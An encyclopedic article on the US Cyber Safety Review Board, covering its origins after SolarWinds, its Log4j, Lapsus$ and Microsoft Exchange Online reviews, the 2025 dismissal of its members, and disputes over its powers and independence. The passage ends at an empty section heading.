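# The US Cyber Safety Review Board: its reviews, the dismissal of its members and its use as a model for AI

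## How the board was created and the SolarWinds review it never held

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was a panel of US officials and private security experts that examined major cyber incidents and published reports on what had gone wrong. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in February 2022 and dismissed its members in January 2025, when they had completed three reviews and were partway through a fourth. The board was loosely modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. Bills in Congress in 2026 would create a similar board for incidents involving AI.

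The board was created in response to an espionage campaign that became public in December 2020. Hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the company SolarWinds. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. The hackers stole information from the Treasury Department, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, among others.

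### The order, the charter and the members

President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028, the White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), signed on May 12, 2021. Most of the order concerns the government's own networks and the software it buys, but Section 5 directed the DHS secretary to establish the board under a 2002 law that lets the secretary set up advisory committees. It called for members from private companies and from the Defense and Justice Departments, the National Security Agency, the FBI and DHS's own Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Every two years the secretary was to name a chair and a deputy, one from government and one from industry, and decide whether to extend the board.

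The secretary signed a charter that set out the working details and promised five full-time CISA employees to support the members. When the board launched, the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit whose Tony Sager was among the first members, reported that CISA would manage, support and fund the board, and that CISA's director would appoint the members.

The board had 15 unpaid members, eight from government and seven from the private sector. Robert Silvers, a DHS undersecretary, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was the deputy chair. A later roster, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, includes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, and Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had moved to SentinelOne, another security company. The private-sector members kept their jobs but served in a personal capacity. They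 had to be US citizens able to obtain a security clearance, and federal ethics rules applied to them.

### How a review worked

The order required the secretary to convene the board whenever the president asked or the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the team through which federal agencies manage their response to a serious incident. The secretary could also convene it at will, and in October 2021 delegated that power to the CISA director. The members could not simply pick their own cases. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a set of official answers to common questions, gives the authority to assign a review only to the president, the secretary and the director. However, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a policy brief from the Atlantic Council think tank, credits the members with the final say over priorities.

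The board was set up to review "significant cyber incidents", a term from Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. The definition can also cover a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. An incident is significant if it is likely, alone or together with related incidents, to do demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Because the harm only has to be likely, a software flaw could qualify before anyone had done much damage with it.

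Once they had a case, the members met regularly as a full board while subcommittees pursued particular lines of inquiry. They sent written requests for information to companies and agencies, interviewed experts, and received assessments from the intelligence agencies. Cooperation was voluntary. In assessing its first review, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that more than 80 companies had responded, but that some organizations had refused some or all of its requests. It called that case an "easy" one for cooperation because few of the organizations involved were under investigation for their role in the event. It expected more difficulty with an incident centered on a single organization that had reasons to withhold information.

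Members who were working executives had conflicts of interest. Every member filed financial disclosures, and career ethics lawyers at DHS approved each decision on recusal, or withdrawal from a particular review. Members had to withdraw if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's, or if they had a financial stake. For the review of Microsoft that began in August 2023, CISA reported four recusals. ProPublica, the investigative news organization, later counted six, made up of three private members, including Adkins, and three officials from two agencies. Each agency sent one replacement. DHS would not tell ProPublica why the officials had withdrawn.

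The chair delivered the finished report to the CISA director and the DHS secretary. According to DFRLab, the secretary then passed the full version to the president and released an unclassified one to the public. Section 5 of the order required the secretary to send the board's advice to the president but did not mention publication, so release was in practice the secretary's decision. The charter also let the board put classified and other sensitive material in a nonpublic annex.

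The board could not fine companies or order repairs, and no agency had to respond to its recommendations. It also lacked subpoena power, the legal authority to compel documents or testimony, and had no statute or budget of its own. It lacked these because a president had created it by order, and only Congress can appropriate money or grant subpoena power. The board asked Congress for both in October 2022.

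### The comparison with the NTSB

People in computer security had wanted a "cyber NTSB" for decades, but the Cyber Safety Review Board differed greatly from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The staff and budget figures below come from *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, which Tarah Wheeler wrote with Adam Shostack after the board's first report. The comparison of membership draws on the security news site OODA Loop.

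| | CSRB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order; part of DHS | Statute; independent agency |
| Members | 15, part-time, no Senate confirmation | 5, full-time, confirmed by the Senate |
| Staff | About 5 | About 400 |
| Budget | $2.8 million, through CISA | $153 million, from Congress |
| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoena power |
| Choice of cases | President, DHS secretary or CISA director | Must investigate every major aviation accident |
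| Recommendations | No duty on agencies to reply | Transportation Department must reply within 90 days |

ProPublica wrote in 2024 that the board had no full-time staff. The two counts probably differ because only one includes CISA employees assigned to the board. Members did much of the work themselves, and the board said in its own assessment that they had covered staffing gaps in their spare time. Silvers defended the arrangement, telling ProPublica that a new agency with a professional workforce would be "exceedingly expensive", take many years and draw scarce talent away from the rest of government.

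The NTSB also lacked independence at first. It began inside the Department of Transportation and often had to investigate the Federal Aviation Administration, an agency of the same department. Congress separated it from the department some years later. DFRLab sees the same problem with the CSRB, which relies on CISA for staff and money. CISA helps civilian agencies protect their networks, so when the board reviews a breach at one of those agencies, it has to consider CISA's own performance.

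The analogy with the NTSB has limits. The NTSB hands a case to the police or the FBI if the crash turns out to be a crime, whereas a cyber board routinely investigates hostile intrusions. A cyber board's evidence is also more likely to include trade secrets and classified material than the evidence from a train derailment.

The difference between the NTSB and the CSRB that mattered for SolarWinds was how their cases were chosen. The NTSB must by law investigate a major air crash, even if officials would not welcome the result. The president had instructed the CSRB to review SolarWinds first, but the officials who assigned its reviews set that instruction aside.

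### The SolarWinds review

Section 5(d) of the order required the board's first review to "relate to the cyber activities that prompted" the formation of a coordination group in December 2020. GAO confirms that this was the SolarWinds group, formed on December 16. The board was to send its recommendations to the secretary within 90 days of being established.

The order set no date for establishing the board, and DHS did not launch it until almost nine months later, in February 2022. A serious flaw had been found in late 2021 in Log4j, open-source software used on millions of computers, and DHS assigned the board to review that instead of SolarWinds. In its later explanation, CISA did not name SolarWinds and mentioned only an "initial expectation" that the first review would address "a different incident".

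When the Log4j report came out in July 2022, reporters pressed officials about the missing SolarWinds review. "We have fully complied with the executive order," Silvers told them, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Safety Review Board Closes the Book on SolarWinds* (2022). He said the White House and DHS had decided together that Log4j was the best use of the board at the time. Adkins added that the board had found many parallels between the two events. By ProPublica's count, the report mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat and vice chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, offered an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have required CISA and the national cyber director to review SolarWinds.

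The clause was still in force when GAO audited the order's implementation. ProPublica reported in July 2024 that the auditors' draft had found the requirement unmet and recommended that DHS direct the board to review SolarWinds. DHS objected in a letter, arguing that the references in the Log4j report and earlier research by CISA had met the "intent" of the clause, and that a review now would be "duplicative of prior work and an imprudent use of resources". GAO relented and marked the requirement as fully implemented in its final report of April 2024.

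GAO reached that rating by accepting the Log4j report and a 2021 review by the National Security Council, the president's security staff, in place of the review the order had called for. The council's review is secret. GAO had not seen it, and told ProPublica that it had interviewed "key contributors" instead. The final report credits "the federal government", not the board, with having reviewed SolarWinds. Trey Herr, a co-author of reports on both the board and the hack, told ProPublica he did not know why GAO would treat a private council review and a board report on another subject as equivalent. The rating does not mean that the board did what the president ordered, because the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

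Whether the board should have reviewed SolarWinds is more open to debate. Silvers's main reason for not doing so was that government and industry had already "closely studied" the hack, and that the board should review incidents where there was more left to learn. CISA does list prior public analysis among the factors for choosing cases, but that list dates from January 2024, almost two years after the decision. Wheeler and Shostack describe the same belief in Washington in 2021 and 2022, when many policymakers took the intelligence agencies' word that they knew enough. That belief now looks weaker, because the journalist Kim Zetter later reported that the Justice Department had detected the hack six months earlier than first disclosed, a fact that a public inquiry could have brought out. Companies and agencies also can't learn from a classified study they never see, an objection that Steven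 Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made to the council's review.

DHS also called the order's 90-day deadline "unachievable", and the board agreed it could not do a proper review in that time. But its Log4j review took nearly 136 days, so the deadline was no reason to choose Log4j over SolarWinds.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told ProPublica he was "deeply concerned" that the board had avoided SolarWinds because a review would have had to document "serious negligence by the U.S. government". His suspicion is understandable, since most of the board's members were federal officials and a DHS undersecretary chaired it, but ProPublica cited no document or insider to confirm it. DFRLab reports another guess among commentators, that a board without subpoena power could not practicably have investigated such a prominent attack.

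Once inside their victims' networks, the hackers exploited a weakness in Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services, which lets an organization's staff sign in once to reach many services. In June 2024 ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, said he had discovered the weakness in 2016, years before the attack. ProPublica reported that he warned the company repeatedly and that it rebuffed him each time. Microsoft has not disputed his account, though its president, Brad Smith, had told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service" (quoted in ProPublica's *The Big Story*, 2024). None of the published reports on SolarWinds identified or interviewed Harris. GAO's 2022 study of the hack dealt with its effects on the government, and the auditors did not contact Microsoft.

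In ProPublica's July article, security experts and elected officials say a SolarWinds review would have exposed Microsoft's weak security culture. They say the resulting changes might have prevented or softened the next major intrusion, in 2023, when Chinese hackers got into the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud. Wyden called prevention "possible". DHS replied that the two incidents were "quite different" and that a review of the first would not necessarily have uncovered the gaps behind the second.

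The timing supports the critics. If a SolarWinds review had taken as long as the Log4j review, it would have appeared in the summer of 2022, about a year before the Chinese intrusion became public, and DFRLab notes that Microsoft's identity systems figured in both attacks. It is less certain that the board would have found what ProPublica found. The board expected companies to hold back in cases like this, and it could not have compelled Microsoft to hand over internal warnings. Harris had left the company in August 2020, so either Microsoft would have had to direct the board to him or he would have had to come forward himself.

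## The reviews of Log4j, Lapsus$ and the Microsoft intrusion

### Log4j

The board reviewed a flaw in Log4j instead of the SolarWinds intrusion. Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing. Developers copy such tools into their own products rather than write new ones, and Log4j was in thousands of software packages. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit.

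In July 2013 a member of the open-source community proposed a feature that let Log4j look up data on other computers, and the volunteers accepted it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the feature had no protection against a lookup that led to an attacker's computer. Programs that use Log4j routinely record text from outsiders, such as usernames. An attacker could therefore submit a specially worded line that, once Log4j recorded it, made the program fetch and run the attacker's code. The attack required no password and no mistake by a user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

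An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache's volunteers work in the open, so outsiders could watch them prepare the fix. On December 9, a day before the fix was officially released, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The board thought the company might have worked out the flaw from the draft fix, but couldn't confirm it. Five days after the post, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

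Every organization now had to find out for itself whether it used Log4j, because Apache gives its software away and does not know who uses it. Log4j was often buried inside a component of another product, where common scanning tools had trouble finding it. Software makers can publish lists of a product's components, known as software bills of materials, but none of the groups that discussed them with the board reported using one to find Log4j. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

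The board consulted nearly 80 organizations and individuals, including Apache, security companies and the cyber agencies of Israel and the United Kingdom. It also questioned the Chinese government, because press reports suggested that Beijing had punished Alibaba for being slow to tell the authorities about the flaw. An attaché at the Chinese embassy delivered a statement praising Alibaba and would not answer further questions. The board could not confirm the punishment, but it warned that Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which could give the state time to exploit a flaw before a fix is available.

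Much of the technical detail was already public. The board added an estimate of the harm, based on company data and classified intelligence. It found that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts predicted, and it learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It also found no evidence that Chinese, Iranian, North Korean or Russian hackers had used the flaw before December 9. The board acknowledged that these findings were uncertain, because many organizations did not track such attacks and few had to report them.

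The board also concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have caught the problem in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

The Log4j report came out on July 11, 2022, after 136 days instead of the 90 allowed. The board admitted that it had failed to reach some sectors, including medical devices and home networking equipment.

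Many of the 19 recommendations repeated existing good practice, such as keeping an accurate inventory of software. Others called for public and private money to maintain important open-source projects, and for security training in computer science degrees. In Recommendation 16, the board asked NIST and CISA to study a "Cyber Safety Reporting System" modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. People would report weaknesses voluntarily and anonymously, without fear of punishment, so the system could gather warnings that a review of a single major incident would miss. A working group was to decide within six months how the system might operate and whether collecting so many weaknesses in one place would be dangerous.

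The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* credited the Log4j report with influencing a White House recommendation to make software companies responsible for insecure products and a CISA plan for the safe use of open-source software in government. The board gave no evidence that either would have been different without its report, and it did not mention the reporting system. It also cited Cloudflare's finding that Log4j was still a top target in 2023. That supports the board's forecast, but it suggests that many organizations had not followed its advice to update.

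### Lapsus$

The second review dealt with Lapsus$, a loose group based mainly in the United Kingdom and Brazil that began attacking well-known companies and government agencies in 2021. It stole data and demanded money, though it rarely followed up on the demands. It had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers. It announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram and polled them on whom to attack next. Its members worked with other criminals, so the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) covers several similar groups and does not try to settle who carried out which attack.

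These groups mostly got in by deceiving people. They sent employees to fake login pages (phishing) and called help desks while posing as staff who needed a new password. Some flooded an employee's phone with requests to approve a login, sometimes late at night, until the employee gave in. Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders and offered people at phone companies as much as $20,000 a week.

Phone companies were valuable targets because many services confirm a login by texting a code. In a "SIM swap", the attacker gets the phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card they control. The codes then go to the attacker, who can use them to enter the victim's accounts or reset the passwords. Lapsus$ did this by hijacking the accounts of phone company employees and using the companies' customer tools. A researcher told the board that some shop workers would perform a swap for $500 to $1,000.

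Attackers also reached their targets through suppliers. In January 2022, one attacker took over the computer of a customer-support contractor at an outsourcing firm. The attacker used it to reach the internal tools of the firm's client, a technology provider, to get at the provider's customers. Security researchers did not see any of the groups use a previously unknown software flaw.

The board heard from nearly 40 organizations and individuals and drew on about 130 public sources. Several victims cooperated, but others declined, and the board cited these refusals when it asked Congress for limited subpoena power. It named victims only if they agreed or their involvement was already public.

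The board found that login codes sent by text message or voice call no longer gave most organizations enough protection, and acknowledged that security specialists already widely recognized this. The review's comparison of victims was more useful. Organizations that confirmed logins through an app or a physical device withstood attacks better, as did those that quickly spotted unusual account activity. Some victims had never considered their outsourcing firms in their risk assessments, even though those firms had access to sensitive systems.

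DHS published the report in August 2023, with 10 recommendations. The board urged organizations to stop using text-message codes and adopt passwordless logins that resist phishing. It wanted phone companies to check identity more strictly before a SIM swap, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to enforce this. It also asked Congress to consider funding programs that steer young hackers toward legal work. Such programs existed in Britain and the Netherlands but not in the United States.

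In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules to protect consumers from SIM swaps. The board reported in its review of the year that the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, had cited its recommendation that the agency "take action to support consumer privacy and cut off these scams". That is better evidence of influence than anything the board listed for Log4j, because the regulator itself named the recommendation. CISA and the National Security Agency also issued guidance in October on obstacles to safer logins. In September, a month after the report came out, attackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM.

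### The Microsoft intrusion

The third review centered on one company, which had an obvious interest in how the intrusion was portrayed. The board had expected trouble getting answers in such cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how hackers read government email through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China. Researchers have tracked it for over 20 years, and the industry links it to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies.

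When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret signing key. Other parts of the service check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for every account it covers, so the hackers did not need anyone's password.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The 2016 key therefore still worked in 2023.

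A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, because business and government accounts use separate keys. But customers had asked for a single place to look up both kinds of key, and Microsoft provided one without properly updating the code that told them apart, so its email service accepted tokens for business and government accounts that were signed with a consumer key. Storm-0558 could therefore use the stolen key to get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

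From May 2023 the hackers entered selected mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken traveled to Beijing.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. Few if any other victims had that license. When the Commerce Department learned that it was a victim too, Microsoft could switch on the log but could not supply earlier records, because it had never collected them. Few organizations studied the log closely,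 so paying for it would not have been enough by itself.

Microsoft at first assumed the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices on its early advice, but this didn't help the investigation. Microsoft recognized the forged tokens on June 26, and by the next day it believed it had shut the hackers out. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked suspicious, and learned only later from the FBI that hackers had been in his account.

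### How Microsoft came to correct its account

DHS announced the Microsoft review on August 11, 2023, and the board dated its report March 20, 2024. The board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft; its competitors Amazon, Google and Oracle; the affected departments; and the British and Canadian cyber agencies. It wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully and that it believed the company had answered every question as well as it could.

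The most important exchange was about how the hackers had obtained the key. In a blog post on September 6, 2023, Microsoft said that a system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, a "crash dump", with the key inside. It said staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers probably took it through an engineer's account that they had compromised that year. Microsoft also said that its technical investigation was over.

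Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The theft could have happened that way, but the company had no evidence that it did. It told the board this in November 2023 and said it was considering an update. The board kept asking in writing when Microsoft would correct the post. In one reply, Microsoft declined to explain its thinking because doing so "would entail disclosure of attorney-client privileged information". On March 5, 2024, it promised an update "in the near future". It added a correction to the post on March 12, eight days before the date of the board's report.

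Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board rightly disagreed. A customer who believed the September post would have wrongly thought that Microsoft knew how the hackers got in and had fixed the weakness. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a malicious insider to a quantum computer. When the review ended, it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and could not rule out that they had taken others. The corrected post kept a version of the crash-dump theory as the "leading hypothesis".

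The correction is still the clearest evidence of what a review board can add. The security company Wiz had already argued that the stolen key could open many more kinds of applications than Microsoft had indicated, and CISA had found gaps in Microsoft's public statements. But only Microsoft knew that the crash dump was missing, and it disclosed this publicly only after months of questions from the board. The account of those questions comes from the board itself, though the dates of Microsoft's post and its correction are public. The board could not compel a correction, so its main leverage was probably the report it was about to publish. Customers went on relying on a false explanation for four months after the board learned of the error.

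### The verdict on Microsoft and what followed

The board wrote in its first two reports that it did not intend to assign blame, but in the third, which DHS released on April 2, 2024, it held Microsoft responsible. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". A news story carried by Fortune (2024) called the report a "scathing indictment".

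The board based its verdict on a series of failures. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, or had set up an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023. Without the flaw in token checking, the hackers could not have reached any government department's mailboxes. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a company it had acquired connect to its network with a laptop that Storm-0558 had already compromised. The board also cited the late correction of the blog post and a separate intrusion by Russian intelligence, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, during the review.

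The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors. Google had redesigned its systems after the 2009 attack so that, where possible, it records each token it issues and can reject any it did not issue. Amazon signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action. The board learned of these practices from Google and Amazon, which had an interest in looking better than Microsoft. The rest of the board's case against Microsoft does not depend on their accounts, because the facts about the old key and the checking flaw came from Microsoft.

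The report has 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with deadlines, and to consider putting off new cloud features until security had substantially improved. It told all cloud companies to:

- replace signing keys automatically and often;
- give customers security logs at no extra charge;
- correct significant errors in their public statements promptly;
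- report suspected attacks by foreign states to the government, even if no law requires it.

The board recommended that the government conduct special security reviews of the cloud services federal agencies use after especially serious incidents. It also wanted CISA to check every year which security practices the major providers had adopted, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer.

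Microsoft started making changes before the report appeared. It fixed the checking flaw and replaced its other signing keys by early July 2023. In November it announced a company-wide program called the Secure Future Initiative, and it also changed its security leadership. By the time of the report it had stopped reserving detailed logs for customers who paid extra. The board knew about the initiative but still thought the chief executive and directors should oversee the work themselves.

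It is harder to establish how far Microsoft and the other companies carried out the recommendations, because none of them had to report back. Rob Joyce, who represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote on April 6, 2024, that he had seen "significant effort by Microsoft" to improve its basic security, but this was only four days after the report's release, too early to show what the recommendations had achieved. *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, a 2025 article from the professional association ISACA, advises organizations on how to put the recommendations into practice but does not measure whether anyone has followed that advice. The board itself could not check after DHS dismissed its members in January 2025.

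## Salt Typhoon, the dismissal of the members and the dispute over the board's powers

When DHS dismissed the members, they were reviewing a Chinese intrusion into telecommunications companies in the United States and abroad. The security industry calls the hackers Salt Typhoon. They got into nine US companies, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, and targeted the communications of prominent people, including some connected to Donald Trump and JD Vance. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports that the hackers probably exploited the systems phone companies use to handle official wiretap requests.

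The board opened its review in late 2024, while companies and the government were still responding to the intrusion. A dismissed member said the review was still at an early stage, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

### The dismissal

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, acting DHS secretary Benjamine Huffman ended "all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS, effective immediately". In the memo, quoted by Defense One (2025), he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first. He told outgoing members they were welcome to reapply.

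That reason applied to every DHS committee. It explains little in the board's case, since the members were unpaid and the budget was only $2.8 million. Troy Edgar was slightly more specific at his February confirmation hearing for deputy secretary. He said the board had been "going in the wrong direction" and would be "reconstituted at the right time".

Accounts differ on which members were dismissed. Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) cites three people who said DHS had removed the non-government members, while SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that DHS removed all members. Chris Krebs's company told TechTarget (2025) that he had resigned two days before the memo. CISA then dismissed some of the staff who worked on the review. According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025), they were among at least 130 probationary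 employees whom the agency fired before a court ordered it to reinstate them.

Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had left the board in spring 2024, told Axios that any new members would probably have to start from scratch. They would have interview notes, but in her experience only people who had been in the room understood them well enough to write a report.

Protests began within days. A January 29 letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but called the dismissals, with no replacements ready, "brash and shortsighted". On May 30 four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, asked Noem to restore the board. Their letter, reproduced in full in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on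 DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025), said the public had lost "a fuller accounting of the origin, scope, scale, and severity" of the intrusions. The senators also wanted an analysis of how each break-in had succeeded, with advice to help phone companies prevent the next one. They weakened their case by mistakenly listing SolarWinds among the board's investigations.

House Republicans also asked Noem in March 2025 for documents on the federal response to Salt Typhoon and another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Requests DHS Briefing on CISA's Role as SRMA* (2025). Those documents would not necessarily show how the hackers had got into the companies. That November, Rosenzweig wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that no independent review of the intrusion had ever appeared.

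### Why "disbanded" is only partly accurate

The board still exists in law, although many reports said that Trump had disbanded it. Huffman ended only the memberships, and the administration kept the executive order behind the board while repealing other cybersecurity orders, as Greene (2025) points out in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* DHS could therefore fill the seats without a new order or an act of Congress.

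In practice there has been no board since January 2025. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), published in Newsweek in late November 2026, reported that the seats were still empty and that DHS had announced no new members. That is still the case in December 2026. CISA, whose director was supposed to appoint the members, has also had no permanent head since January 2025.

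Hanson wrote after failures that month at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Officials had not tied any of the failures to hackers. The organizations mostly investigated themselves, and no federal agency published a single account covering all the failures. A working board might not have done so either, since it had never reviewed an outage with no attacker, although such an outage can count as a significant cyber incident.

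### Subpoena power

The members had wanted stronger powers well before they were dismissed. In its October 2022 self-review, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Congress to establish it in statute and give it a limited subpoena power. Some organizations had declined to help even with the Log4j review, and the board argued that it needed evidence from companies just as air crash investigators need data from the scene. It expected to use the power rarely. It also asked for permanent staff, a predictable budget and a target of 120 days per review. CISA had still not assigned all five of the full-time employees promised in the charter.

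CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, the text of a law DHS proposed in 2023, would let the board subpoena companies. The chair would first ask a company for information. If the answer was inadequate, the chair could seek a subpoena, which would need the votes of two-thirds of the federal members taking part. Private members could recommend a subpoena but could not join the deliberations or vote. Those voting would have to consider whether the board could get the material another way, and whether a subpoena would disrupt a criminal case, intelligence work or diplomacy. If the company still refused, the attorney general could take it to court.

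The draft also gave companies a reason to cooperate before being subpoenaed. Anything they handed over voluntarily, including in reply to a request, would be exempt from freedom of information laws, and in most cases nobody could use it against them in court. Regulators could not base a penalty on information that came only from a voluntary submission. Subpoenaed material would not get these protections. The draft would not let the board subpoena government agencies, so even under this law it could not have compelled federal departments to give evidence about SolarWinds.

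*The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record of a hearing on January 17, 2024, includes industry's objections to giving the board subpoena power. John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobby group for 80 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He said the power was premature because CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious incidents. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council replied that such a report was like the label on a folder, and that the board would supply the contents.

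Miller also feared that subpoenas would turn CISA from a partner of industry into an adversary. Herr answered that the board, unlike a prosecutor or regulator, did not punish anyone. The board had no legal power to punish, but Herr's answer became less reassuring in April, when the board publicly held Microsoft responsible for the 2023 intrusion.

Miller still objected that companies would see a conflict of interest if their competitors sat on a board with subpoena power, even if those members had no vote. Tarah Wheeler, who wanted a much stronger board, partly agreed. She said the existing board "absolutely should not have subpoena power", but that an independent one should.

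Greene suggests that appointed officials outside the board approve each subpoena. He expects that companies would rarely resist if they knew the subpoena power existed. Microsoft had cooperated without it, but he thinks other companies may not. Dmitri Alperovitch, one of the dismissed members, drew the same conclusion from Salt Typhoon. He said in April 2025 that some phone companies had told CISA they would not share details of the intrusion because the board was part of the agency.

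### Independence from CISA

Greene's account of the same episode suggests a different remedy, which is to make the board clearly independent. He led the White House team that drafted the executive order, and later worked at CISA and sat on the board during the Salt Typhoon review. He writes that companies, including victims, feared that anything they told CISA's incident responders would be shared with the board. From late fall until he left on January 20, he spent much of his time assuring them that it would not. Some were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA, whose job was to help them defend themselves. He calls the failure to make the board's independence clear "perhaps the biggest mistake we made" in designing it.

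A subpoena could have produced documents for the board months later, but it could not have made companies speak freely to CISA while hackers were still in their networks, and it might have made them more guarded. The Salt Typhoon experience is therefore a stronger argument for separating the board from CISA than for giving the board subpoena power. This argument rests on the recollections of two former members who want the board back, but they agree on why companies were nervous.

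Greene would move the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. He would also amend the charter to say that the board has no special access to other agencies' investigations or response work. In 2022, by contrast, the board wanted protection from interference but was content for DHS and CISA to keep supplying its staff and money. Moving the staff to the White House office would also have drawbacks. It would bring the board closer to the president, and according to Rosenzweig, the country had no national cyber director as of November 20, 2026.

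Wheeler wanted a separate civilian agency with full-time investigators. The DHS bill would have required a board inside the department, with members appointed by the secretary. It set no limits on dismissing members, so it would not have stopped Huffman from removing them.

### Conflicts of interest

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who then chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wanted DHS to examine the board's structure before bringing it back. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025) quotes his March 2025 letter to Noem. He argued that nobody could guarantee that part-time members with industry jobs would act only in a personal capacity. An executive, he wrote, might "curry favor" with CISA's director to win a seat and then investigate a competitor, and companies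 that feared this would hold back information. He opposed giving the board subpoena power while these concerns persisted.

The board had rules on disclosure and recusal, and some members withdrew from the Microsoft review under them, so Garbarino went too far when he wrote that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". But he was right that outsiders could not check how well the rules worked, since the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would not explain all of the recusals. The DHS *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) also exempts the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public.

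Herr told the senators that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it examined to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to withdraw. The board could already bring in outside experts for a case, and Greene suggests letting it add temporary voting members as well. ITI's member companies disagreed over whether industry should have seats. Some valued what security companies know about current threats, while others worried that competitors on the board would be biased.

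### Which incidents to review

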